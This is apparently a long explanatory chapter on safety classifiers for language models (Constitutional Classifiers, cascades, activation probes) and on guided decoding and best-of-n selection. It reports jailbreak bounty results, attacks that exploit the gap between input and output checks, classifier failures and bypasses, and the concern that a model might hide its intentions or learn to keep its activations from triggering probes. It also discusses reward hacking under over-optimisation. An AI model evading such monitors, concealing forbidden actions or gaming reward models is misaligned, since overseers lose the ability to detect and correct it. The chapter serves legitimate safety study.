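How researchers split their data can also change a classifier's measured accuracy. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of LlavaGuard, a guard for images and text. It was 91.3% accurate when they split the examples at random, but 33.4% when they held back whole groups of related examples for testing. A random split leaves near-copies of the test items in the training data, while an operator's future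 traffic will include groups that nobody has labelled yet. But a different way of reading the same activations stayed above 98% on both splits.

Young recommends testing guards on prompts that have never been public. Developers can also measure false alarms on real traffic. *PGuard* (2026) reports that different versions of its guard blocked 3.69–5.05% of harmless text queries from real users and 2.32–2.80% of harmless responses. Most versions did worse on XSTest and another public test of over-refusal, flagging 13.63–15.35% of queries. Even at a rate of 3.69%, a service with a million harmless queries a day would block nearly 37,000 of them.

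## Classifier systems in large-scale use

A guard that wrongly blocks nearly 4% of harmless queries is of little use to a popular service, even if it catches most attacks. If the service checks everything its users and model write, the check must also be fast and use little computing. Anthropic has described two such systems in detail. The first, from 2025, added 23.7% to the computing needed for each answer, and its 2026 successor adds about 1%.

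### Cost, delay and false alarms

A classifier that needs a quarter as much computing as the model adds that amount to every answer, although nearly all answers are harmless. If the model writes 50 tokens a second and the classifier waits for a complete answer of 1,000 tokens, the user sees nothing for 20 seconds. Chat services usually avoid this wait by streaming, or showing each token as the model writes it. The classifier then has to judge unfinished text, and the user may read part of a harmful answer before the classifier stops it. In a service that answers 10 million requests a day, a false positive rate of 0.38% would mean about 38,000 harmless requests flagged each day, and a rate of 0.05% about 5,000.

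*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to keep Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The system had to have a low cost, support streaming and raise few false alarms. The researchers concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards on most questions in a field, because they reasoned that a non-expert needs reliable, detailed help with many steps. If a process has ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer on each, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6%, assuming that the steps are independent and that the attacker cannot fill the gaps from other sources.

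### From a constitution to two classifiers

The system starts from a constitution, a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The permitted categories help limit over-refusal because the classifier learns from them to distinguish harmless chemistry from harmful chemistry.

A language model without safety training then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and paraphrases these texts and rewrites some in the style of known attacks, while another model generates new attacks. Sharma and colleagues also added many harmless queries from contractors. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the constitution and generate new examples instead of collecting them by hand.

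The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier reads only the answer, and at each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Once the system has stopped an answer it cannot resume, so what matters is the highest score so far:

$$p_t=\max_{\tau\le t}\sigma(z_\tau),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $z_\tau$ is the classifier's raw score, or logit, at token $\tau$. If four tokens in a row score 0.02, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.30, a system with a threshold of 0.6 stops at the third, so the lower score at the fourth makes no difference. Training on the maximum from the start can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token affects the weights. Sharma and colleagues therefore began by training on each token's score separately and moved gradually to the maximum.

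### A robust prototype and a usable version

The prototype guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers fine-tuned from the same model. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack it, of whom about 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a strategy that drew detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one in more than 3,000 estimated hours. None of the 113 relevant reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical.

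The usable version covered only chemical weapons and had smaller classifiers, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the work, describes a test with 10,000 machine-written attack prompts, in which the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The 86% rate is so high partly because Sharma and colleagues had removed prompts that failed even against a model without safety training.

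The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. That is too few to be statistically significant, so the true increase could have been noticeably higher or lower. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions, where harmless requests look most like forbidden ones.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system of this kind for a week. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 participants got past at least one. They spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of the four had a universal jailbreak, and another had a nearly universal one.

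The challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have responded to the first successful attacks. Even so, participants broke the system within a week, after it had stopped over 95% of attacks in the automated test.

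### Judging an answer together with its prompt

An answer can look harmless on its own but be harmful in light of the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers exploited this gap between the input and output classifiers. Such attacks also made the model less capable, because it had to work around the disguise. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. The difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model even less.

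An exchange classifier replaced the two classifiers. It reads the prompt first, then checks the answer in the context of that prompt, in batches of tokens as the model writes it. The software stores its earlier computations, so it does not reprocess the whole conversation for every batch. The exchange classifier needed no special training because the existing kind of input classifier also worked on whole exchanges.

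The change raised the compute needed for checking by about 50%, because a model the size of Claude Haiku 3.5 replaced the small model that had read answers in the older system.

### A cascade of two classifiers

Most exchanges are so plainly harmless that a weaker classifier can clear them. In a cascade, a cheap first stage reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate second stage. If the stages cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per exchange and the first passes on a share $r$ of the traffic, the average cost is

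$$C=c_1+r\,c_2$$

Cunningham and colleagues' first stage cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. With $c_2=1$, the average cost is 0.333 + 0.100 = 0.433, less than half the cost of sending everything to the second stage. The first stage accounts for about 77% of this total, so halving its cost would save 38%, compared with 12% from passing on half as many exchanges.

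A false alarm in the first stage uses some computing but does not bother the user, so the operator can set that stage's threshold low. A miss is more serious, because the exchange never reaches the second stage. Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from their internal tests.

This system used 5.4 times less compute for checking than the single exchange classifier. A newer second-stage classifier and more efficient software together accounted for a factor of three, and the cascade accounted for the remaining factor of 1.8.

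### Linear probes

Since the first stage is most of the cost, the next saving had to come from there. When a model processes text, it computes long lists of internal numbers, its activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads them. At token $t$ it computes

$$p_t=\sigma(W^\top\psi_t+b)$$

where $\psi_t$ contains the activations from all the layers of the model, $W$ gives each of them a weight and $b$ is a constant. This is the same calculation as in a basic text classifier, but the protected model has already done the expensive part. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

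A single token can produce a misleading spike. During training, the researchers therefore averaged the probe's logits $z_t=W^\top\psi_t+b$ over a window of $M$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}z_{t-k}$$

Averaging the logits over a window of 16 tokens worked best. Suppose that 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 8. The token with a logit of 8 would alone give a probability of harm of 99.97%, but the average logit is −3.25, which gives about 4%. If all 16 tokens have a logit of 2, the average is also 2 and the probability is 88%. The probe therefore responds to steady evidence and ignores an isolated spike. In use, the software replaces the window with a running average that gives older tokens gradually less weight, because it then has to store only one number.

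Training has a further difficulty, which is that each label applies to a whole exchange. Imagine two exchanges with the same harmless opening, only one of which later becomes harmful. The opening then appears once with the label "harmful" and once with the label "harmless", and ordinary training would push its score towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues gave each position in an exchange the weight

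$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

with $\tau=1$. Positions that already look harmful get most of the weight, so the probe can give the opening a low score without much penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight too, and therefore a large penalty. This is useful because one alarm can end an answer.

One study compared probes and classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, with each threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, which was better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as good as the second-stage one. Using fewer layers or leaving out the averaging or the weights made the probe worse. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did, so it burdens scientists more than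 its average refusal rate suggests.

### The combined system

In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to an external classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the two logits:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives a logit of 2 (88%) and the classifier gives −4 (2%), the combined logit is −0.7 (33%). A strongly negative classifier score can therefore outweigh a moderately positive probe score.

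Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025, in a shadow deployment, meaning that it scored requests without affecting the answers. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic as suspicious. The full system flagged 0.05% of traffic, so it would have refused fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges the probe passed on. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that guarding Claude Opus 4 with the system would take roughly 1% more computing.

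| System | Cost of checking (older pair = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and external classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The table supports a smaller improvement than the 87% drop in refusal rate that Anthropic describes, from 0.38% for the first system to 0.05% for the final one. The version of the older design that Cunningham and colleagues ran themselves refused 0.073%, and two of the newer designs refused less than the final one. These rates come from different periods and different Claude models, so small differences between them mean little. The reduction in compute is much clearer, with the final system using over 40 times less than the exchange classifier.

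If one request in 10,000 were harmful, at least four fifths of the flags at a rate of 0.05% would still be false alarms.

### What the red-teaming counts can show

Cunningham and colleagues paid outside participants to attack all four systems. They counted a failure as serious if a single attack got the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The last column gives rough 95% intervals, calculated here from the counts.

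| System | Serious failures | Queries | Failures per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Probe and external classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 |

The intervals are based on the assumption that failures are rare, independent events whose number follows a Poisson distribution. A count of 13 is compatible with an expected number between about 6.9 and 22.2, and a count of 2 with an expected number between about 0.24 and 7.2. Dividing these ranges by the number of queries gives the intervals in the first two rows, which overlap almost completely. Even if the exchange classifier were no better than the older pair, it would have two or fewer of the 15 failures about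 a quarter of the time.

No single newer system is clearly better than the older one on these counts alone. Together, the newer systems had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, and chance would produce a split at least this favourable to them 4–5% of the time. This is moderate evidence that the newer designs are harder to break.

The calculation is also generous because it treats queries as independent, when one person may send thousands of variations on an idea. On the other hand, Cunningham and colleagues made the tests harder to withstand from the cascade onwards by giving participants sample questions with grading criteria and paying more for universal attacks.

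The time participants took to find an attack supports the same conclusion as the counts, but is just as uncertain. Participants found four attacks on the older pair that got all eight questions answered at the half-detail standard, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimates. They found one such attack on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none on the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, and its one serious failure took 30 hours to find.

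No participant in the bounty programme found an attack on the two-stage cascade that drew fully detailed answers to all eight questions. However, Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with considerable effort and automated tools. This is a reason for caution about bounty results, which depend on the time and tools participants have.

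Anthropic has since automated more of the search for jailbreaks. Its goal was for automated methods to find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed in October 2026, after a comparison with bounties run against the biological weapons classifiers from April to September.

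### Independent and shared errors

Companies use several checks in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of attacks and either can block an answer. If their errors are independent, both miss only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the second adds nothing and the total stays at 10%. For two checks with the same miss rate $m$,

$$P(\text{both miss})=m^2+\rho\,m(1-m)$$

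where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. Even a correlation of 0.3 raises the 1% to 3.7%.

In a cascade that blocks an exchange only when both stages flag it, two stages that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 19% if their errors are independent, and 10% if the errors coincide. The second stage can remove false alarms but cannot recover an attack that the first stage missed. The first stage therefore has to miss far fewer attacks than the system as a whole is allowed to miss.

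Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of adding layers to their prototype, using a sample of the prompts that participants had sent. The attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the model's own safety training, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The output classifier thus stopped three quarters of the attacks that had got past the other layers. This doesn't show that the layers' errors were independent, which would require knowing how often the output classifier fails on its own.

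Classifiers trained on the same constitution are likely to share its omissions. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less closely with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other, although all had similar training data. Averaging the scores of the probe and the second-stage classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone, while averaging those of two external classifiers helped only modestly. They chose the best weights for the average using the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

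Anthropic argues that probes are also harder to fool, because an attacker can influence a model's output more easily than its internal activity. The red-teaming tested the system as a whole, so it did not measure this separately. An attacker who searches for inputs that pass every layer will tend to find errors the layers share, and an estimate based on ordinary attacks will then be too optimistic.

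Faults in the surrounding software can disable several layers at once, and a classifier's measured accuracy does not account for traffic that never passes through it. During the bounty programme for the prototype, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported a much larger gap, in which the classifiers had been off for exchanges with contractors for 11 months, according to Anthropic's own risk report.

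### What other companies disclosed in 2026

OpenAI also combines classifiers with refusals by the model itself. Before GPT-6.2 Astra's release in November 2026, an outside evaluator, SecureBio, tested it with and without the biological classifiers. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early variant without classifiers refused only 2.1% of requests in one test of hazardous biology tasks, while earlier models had refused all of them. With the production safeguards on, every variant refused 100%.

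The classifiers had therefore compensated for a failure in the model's own training, as a second layer should. They had also hidden that failure, because a test of the complete system would have given a perfect score whether or not the model itself refused. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in that test without the classifiers. The model's own refusals still matter, because an attacker may get past the classifiers and OpenAI can switch them off for trusted users. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports a related weakness from OpenAI's own tests, quoting the company as adjusting the models' refusal boundaries after "observing regressions in jailbreak resistance".

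OpenAI's biological safeguards for GPT-5 also used a cascade. Its fast first-stage classifier determined whether the content was about biology, while Anthropic's first stage looks for attempted jailbreaks. A topic filter is simpler to specify, but it has to send every ordinary biology question to the next stage.

Google DeepMind has also worked on activation probes, and *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* compares its approach with Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's probes read one middle layer and only the user's input, whereas Anthropic's read all layers and the whole exchange. Google DeepMind's probes also target help with cyberattacks, which is a harder problem than weapons according to the comparison. Known jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method Google DeepMind tried. The two companies tested different attacks on different subjects,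 so this result doesn't show that Google DeepMind's probes are worse than Anthropic's.

### Monitoring the model as well as the user

The classifiers described so far detect people's misuse of a model. Developers also want to detect when a model misbehaves on its own, for example by covering up a forbidden action. They have mostly done this by reading the model's answers and written reasoning, which works less well if the model can solve problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

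Monitors that read a model's internal activity could fill this gap, and Anthropic already runs some in production. But in December 2026 Lindsey wrote that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The weapons probe is easier to train and test, because its developers can generate thousands of labelled examples of forbidden content and pay people to attack it. Examples of a model hiding its intentions are much harder to collect. A model might also learn during reinforcement learning to keep its activations from triggering a probe. Neither Anthropic's nor Google DeepMind's work on misuse addresses this possibility.

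## Classifiers that guide the writing of an answer

Developers can use a classifier's score to shape an answer as well as to block it. They can use the score to change the probability of each token while the model writes, or to choose the best of several finished answers. A bank might block answers in which its assistant recommends shares, and guide the writing of ordinary replies to make them more reassuring.

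### Reweighting the next token

Let $a$ be the attribute that the operator wants, such as a reassuring tone, $y_{<t}$ the prompt and the text so far, and $y_t$ a candidate for the next token. The language model supplies $P(y_t\mid y_{<t})$. The operator wants $P(y_t\mid y_{<t},a)$, the token's probability given that the finished answer will have the attribute. There are two ways to write the probability that $y_t$ comes next and the finished answer has the attribute:

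$$P(a\mid y_{<t})\,P(y_t\mid y_{<t},a)=P(y_t\mid y_{<t})\,P(a\mid y_{\le t})$$

Dividing both sides by $P(a\mid y_{<t})$ gives Bayes' theorem in the form that guided decoding uses:

$$P(y_t\mid y_{<t},a)=P(y_t\mid y_{<t})\,\frac{P(a\mid y_{\le t})}{P(a\mid y_{<t})}$$

The fraction shows how much the token raises the chance of the attribute. If a token doubles that chance, its own probability doubles too.

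Suppose that the assistant has written "Your account is" and that only three tokens can follow. The numbers are invented.

| Next token | Model's probability | Chance of a reassuring answer | Factor | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| locked | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| fine | 0.30 | 0.90 | 2.05 | 0.61 |
| gone | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

Before the next token is chosen, the chance of a reassuring answer is the weighted average 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.44. Dividing each token's chance of leading to a reassuring answer by 0.44 gives the factor that multiplies its probability. "Fine" then overtakes "locked", and would do so even if the account were locked, because the classifier rates only tone.

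Newer methods use a more general rule, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes as

$$P_{\text{new}}(y_t)\propto P(y_t\mid y_{<t})\,e^{\,w\,r(y_{\le t})}$$

where $r$ is a reward for the text so far and $w$ sets the strength of the guidance. If $r$ is the logarithm of the chance of the attribute and $w=1$, this is the Bayes rule again. With $w=2$, the probability of "fine" rises to 0.84.

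$P(a\mid y_{\le t})$ is hard to estimate because it is a prediction about an answer that the model has not finished. Most reward models score complete answers, and *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) points out that applying them to fragments gives noisy scores. Writing several possible continuations and scoring those takes a lot of computation, and the result varies a lot from one attempt to the next. Many methods therefore train a separate predictor for unfinished text.

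PPLM (2019), an early method, used a classifier to adjust the language model's internal activations repeatedly at each generation step. *GeDi* (2020) instead compared the predictions of two other language models, one for text with the desired attribute and one for text with its opposite, and generated text 30 times faster than PPLM. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained a predictor on partial texts and used it to adjust the original model's probabilities. Their method needs only the model's output scores and can combine predictors for several attributes. They tested it on rhyming couplets, topic control and formality in translation.

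### A critic trained on the model's own text

Minbeom Kim, Hwanhee Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation*, took the predictor from reinforcement learning. (Jinhwa Kim and colleagues, who built the Adversarial Prompt Shield, are a different group.) Their method, CriticControl, first appeared as a preprint in 2022. In reinforcement learning, a critic is a network that predicts how much reward a process will earn from its current state. It normally helps to train the language model, but here the language model's weights stay fixed and only the critic changes. Training has three steps:

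1. The language model, a version of GPT-2, completes a prompt at a temperature of 2, which makes its texts more varied.
2. A reward model scores the finished text, for example for how well it fits a topic.
3. The critic predicts this score from every unfinished version of the text, and training reduces its errors.

If $V$ is the critic's prediction and $r_t$ the reward at step $t$, the error is

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(y_{\le t+1})-V(y_{\le t})$$

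with $\gamma=0.99$. The reward is zero until the text ends, so until then the critic learns from its own next prediction. If it predicts 0.5 after one token and 0.8 after the next, the error is 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.29, and the first prediction was too low. The training loss also counts later errors, each weighted about 6% less than the one before, so the final reward helps correct predictions made many tokens earlier.

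During writing, the software multiplies the probability of each of the ten most likely tokens by $V(y_{\le t})/V(y_{<t})$, the same ratio as in the Bayes rule. Limiting this step to ten tokens saves computation. Dividing by $V(y_{<t})$ keeps those ten on the same scale as the rest of the vocabulary.

In the first test, the model continued 20 neutral openings on each of seven topics. People judged whether the texts were on topic, and a larger model measured their perplexity, a score of how unpredictable text is that is usually high for garbled text.

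| Method, with GPT-2 medium | On topic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 16% | 14.1 |
| PPLM | 45% | 62.7 |
| FUDGE | 78% | 69.1 |
| CriticControl | 89% | 17.2 |
| CriticControl, topics not used in training | 73% | 17.6 |

Guidance clearly worked here and damaged fluency far less than the older methods did. The comparison has two weaknesses. The figures for the older methods come from Yang and Klein's paper, so different people judged the texts. CriticControl also always picked the most likely token after reweighting, which tends to lower perplexity with or without guidance. However, a direct comparison supports the ranking. People found CriticControl's text more relevant than FUDGE's in 53% of pairs and less relevant in 32%, and they also preferred its fluency. For unseen topics, Minbeom Kim and colleagues report in slides about the work that control was good for food and climate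 but poor for "Awards" and "Donald Trump".

The other tests show a gap between automatic scores and people's judgements. When the goal was a positive film review, a classifier rated 57% of the unguided texts and 90% of the guided ones as positive. But the same classifier had served as the reward model, so the test measured how well the critic had learned to raise that classifier's scores. When people compared 200 pairs of texts, they found the guided text more positive in 41% of pairs and the unguided text more positive in 36%, a difference that could be chance. They found the unguided text more fluent in 44% of pairs and the guided text more fluent in 38%.

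For toxic language, Minbeom Kim and colleagues used Jigsaw's Perspective service as the judge and a different classifier as the reward model. The measured probability of toxic text fell from 0.52 to 0.08. The two classifiers may still share errors, because the reward model's training data also came from Jigsaw. People found the guided text less toxic in 45% of 200 pairs and the unguided text less toxic in 37%, a difference that again could be due to chance.

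Guidance can also change what a text is about. The toxicity critic raised the probability of words such as "application" and "apps". Minbeom Kim and colleagues explain that a text about technology has fewer opportunities for insults. The change of topic lowers toxicity, but a user who asked about something else gets a worse answer.

### What token-level guidance costs

CriticControl evaluates ten candidates for every token, so a 300-token answer takes 3,000 predictions, while a blocking classifier can read the finished answer once. Minbeom Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this slows the writing and suggest that a critic that scores all candidates at once might help. They also found that training a critic by generating text with models of GPT-3's size took too much computation, so all their results come from versions of GPT-2. Users can now control the topic and tone of instruction-following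 models through the prompt, without this extra computation.

Newer methods can be slow too. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports that ARGS, a method that adds a reward model's score to each candidate token, took an average of 14.05 seconds per prompt. For an answer of 128 tokens, that would be about nine tokens a second.

### Choosing among finished answers

Best-of-n avoids the problem of scoring unfinished text. The model writes $n$ complete answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores each one, and the user sees the highest-scoring answer. The method resembles having the model score its own answers, except that the scores come from a separate model.

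A classifier that picks the best of several finished answers can only choose from what the model writes. If one answer in ten is good, four attempts have a 34% chance of including at least one good answer, and 64 attempts have a 99.9% chance. If one in 10,000 is good, 64 attempts have only a 0.6% chance. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) treats this as the basic limit of sampling methods, and instead uses the reward model to insert a few tokens that steer the text as the model writes.

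Researchers measure how far selection moves a model from its original behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the selected answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely selection has made each answer. To calculate it for best-of-n, let $u$ be the share of the model's answers that score lower than a given answer. For a random answer, every value of $u$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance that all $n$ answers fall below $u$ is $u^n$, so the best one has the probability density $nu^{n-1}$, and the divergence is

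$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 0.64 for $n=4$ and 3.17 for $n=64$, using natural logarithms. For $n=64$, selection makes the chosen answers about 24 times as likely as before, as a geometric average. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula is an upper bound. The true value can be lower when answers repeat. For example, if the model always writes the same answer, choosing among 64 copies changes nothing, so the divergence is zero.

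Best-of-n also cannot make any single answer more than $n$ times as likely. With $n=64$, an answer that the model gives once in a million attempts will reach users at most 64 times in a million.

### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model only approximates what people want. As $n$ grows, the selected answers keep scoring higher, but beyond some point their true quality may fall. This is called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

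Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, and these labels trained smaller reward models, which then did the selecting. The large model's scores counted as true quality. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the improvement in true quality under best-of-n followed

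$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the smaller reward model. To take invented values, if $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the improvement is 0.64 at $n=4$ and 0.99 at $n=64$. It peaks at 1 near $n=150$ and drops to 0.66 at $n=60{,}000$, so the last 59,850 answers would have made the result worse. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then confirmed it in an experiment up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data made over-optimisation less severe. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance.

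Random error explains only part of this. Suppose that an answer's score is its quality plus an independent error, and that quality and error follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point above average in quality. The score overstates the answer's quality, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. For quality to fall, the reward model must make worse errors on unusual answers. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, it may give high scores to answers that are far too long. Gao and colleagues expect this kind of failure to account for most of the decline.

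Their "true" quality was itself a model's score, so the experiment ignored any difference between that model's judgement and people's. Questions with known answers avoid this problem. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a Llama model with 3 billion parameters write up to 512 answers to each question and used a reward model to choose one. Accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K) peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

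### Limiting over-optimisation

The simplest remedy is to stop at a smaller $n$. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare over-optimisation to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as $n$ grows or has a single turning point. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the best setting, but the operator first needs to obtain reliable quality scores for a sample of answers, from people or a stronger model.

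Khalaf and colleagues also tested soft best-of-n, which avoids relying completely on the top score by picking one of the $n$ answers at random, favouring those with higher scores. In one simulation, they made the reward model wrong only on the 5% of answers it scored highest. With $n$ at about 50 or more, well-tuned soft selection gave 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. When a reward model's scores conflicted with true quality throughout, the best setting was to ignore them.

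In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Audrey Huang, Adam Block and colleagues (2025) proved that best-of-n can get worse once $n$ is too large, and designed a selection rule that avoids this problem. The rule limits how far the selected answers can move from the original model's usual output, so extra answers eventually stop affecting the choice. No rule can fully make up for a poor reward model, and the unavoidable loss is larger when the reward model's error is larger or good answers are rarer in the original model's output.

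Yu and colleagues consider this rule too conservative because it penalises all unusual answers equally, including better ones. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unlike those the reward model can judge well, so they subtract a penalty from its score, a method they call caution. The table shows accuracy at the best $n$ and at $n=512$, and includes a version that ignores the reward and picks the answer with the smallest penalty.

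| Test | Reward only | Reward with caution | Smallest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Caution helped on all three tests, although the small network had seen only GSM8K questions. Ignoring the reward worked best on the two harder tests, so the reward model was making the results worse there. Part of the improvement may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a short, correct answer in the required format 976th out of 1,000, and caution moved it to first place. The penalty favours answers that look familiar, so it could penalise a correct answer that takes an unusual approach. Calculating the penalty takes about as much computation as scoring the answer.

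Better reward models allow more selection, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, varied the number of comparisons used to train a reward model from 600 to 300,000 and selected from up to 8,192 answers. A model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true scores. Their theory predicts that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

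$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the divergence allowed. If the improvement were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about a quarter. The formula fitted the results well, though for the smallest reward model $\log M$ without the square root fitted almost equally well. By this theory, an operator with few comparisons should also keep $n$ small, because further selection mostly exploits the reward model's mistakes.

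### Guiding compared with blocking

| | Blocking | Token-level guidance | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | One check of the text | Scores for several candidates at every token | $n-1$ more answers and $n$ scores |
| Access needed | The text | Next-token probabilities | Several answers to one prompt |
| Effect on fluency | None on answers that pass | Can make text less natural | Each answer is the model's own text |
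| Typical error | Withholds a good answer or shows a bad one | Changes the meaning or subject | Picks an answer with a misleadingly high score |

Blocking usually takes much less computing than guiding. Anthropic's probe and classifier add roughly 1% to the computing needed for an answer, while best-of-4 roughly quadruples it. The model can write the four answers at the same time, which reduces the delay but not the computing, and the user still cannot see any text until the software has chosen an answer. With token-level guidance, the user can see the text as the model writes it, but the writing is slower. Of the two guiding methods, only best-of-n is available for many closed models.

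Mistakes in guidance are also harder to notice. Users can complain about refusals and operators can count them, but a user who reads "Your account is fine" can't tell that a tone classifier made that wording more likely. Guidance alone is a weak way to enforce a safety rule, because it makes forbidden text less likely without ruling it out. Best-of-$n$, for example, will show a harmful answer if all $n$ candidates are harmful or if the reward model scores a harmful one highest.

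An operator can filter all $n$ answers and then use the reward model to choose among those that pass. This often avoids a refusal when the first answer fails the filter. But every additional answer is another chance for harmful text to get past the filter, and the reward model may then rank that text highest.

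## Searching for prompts that improve answers

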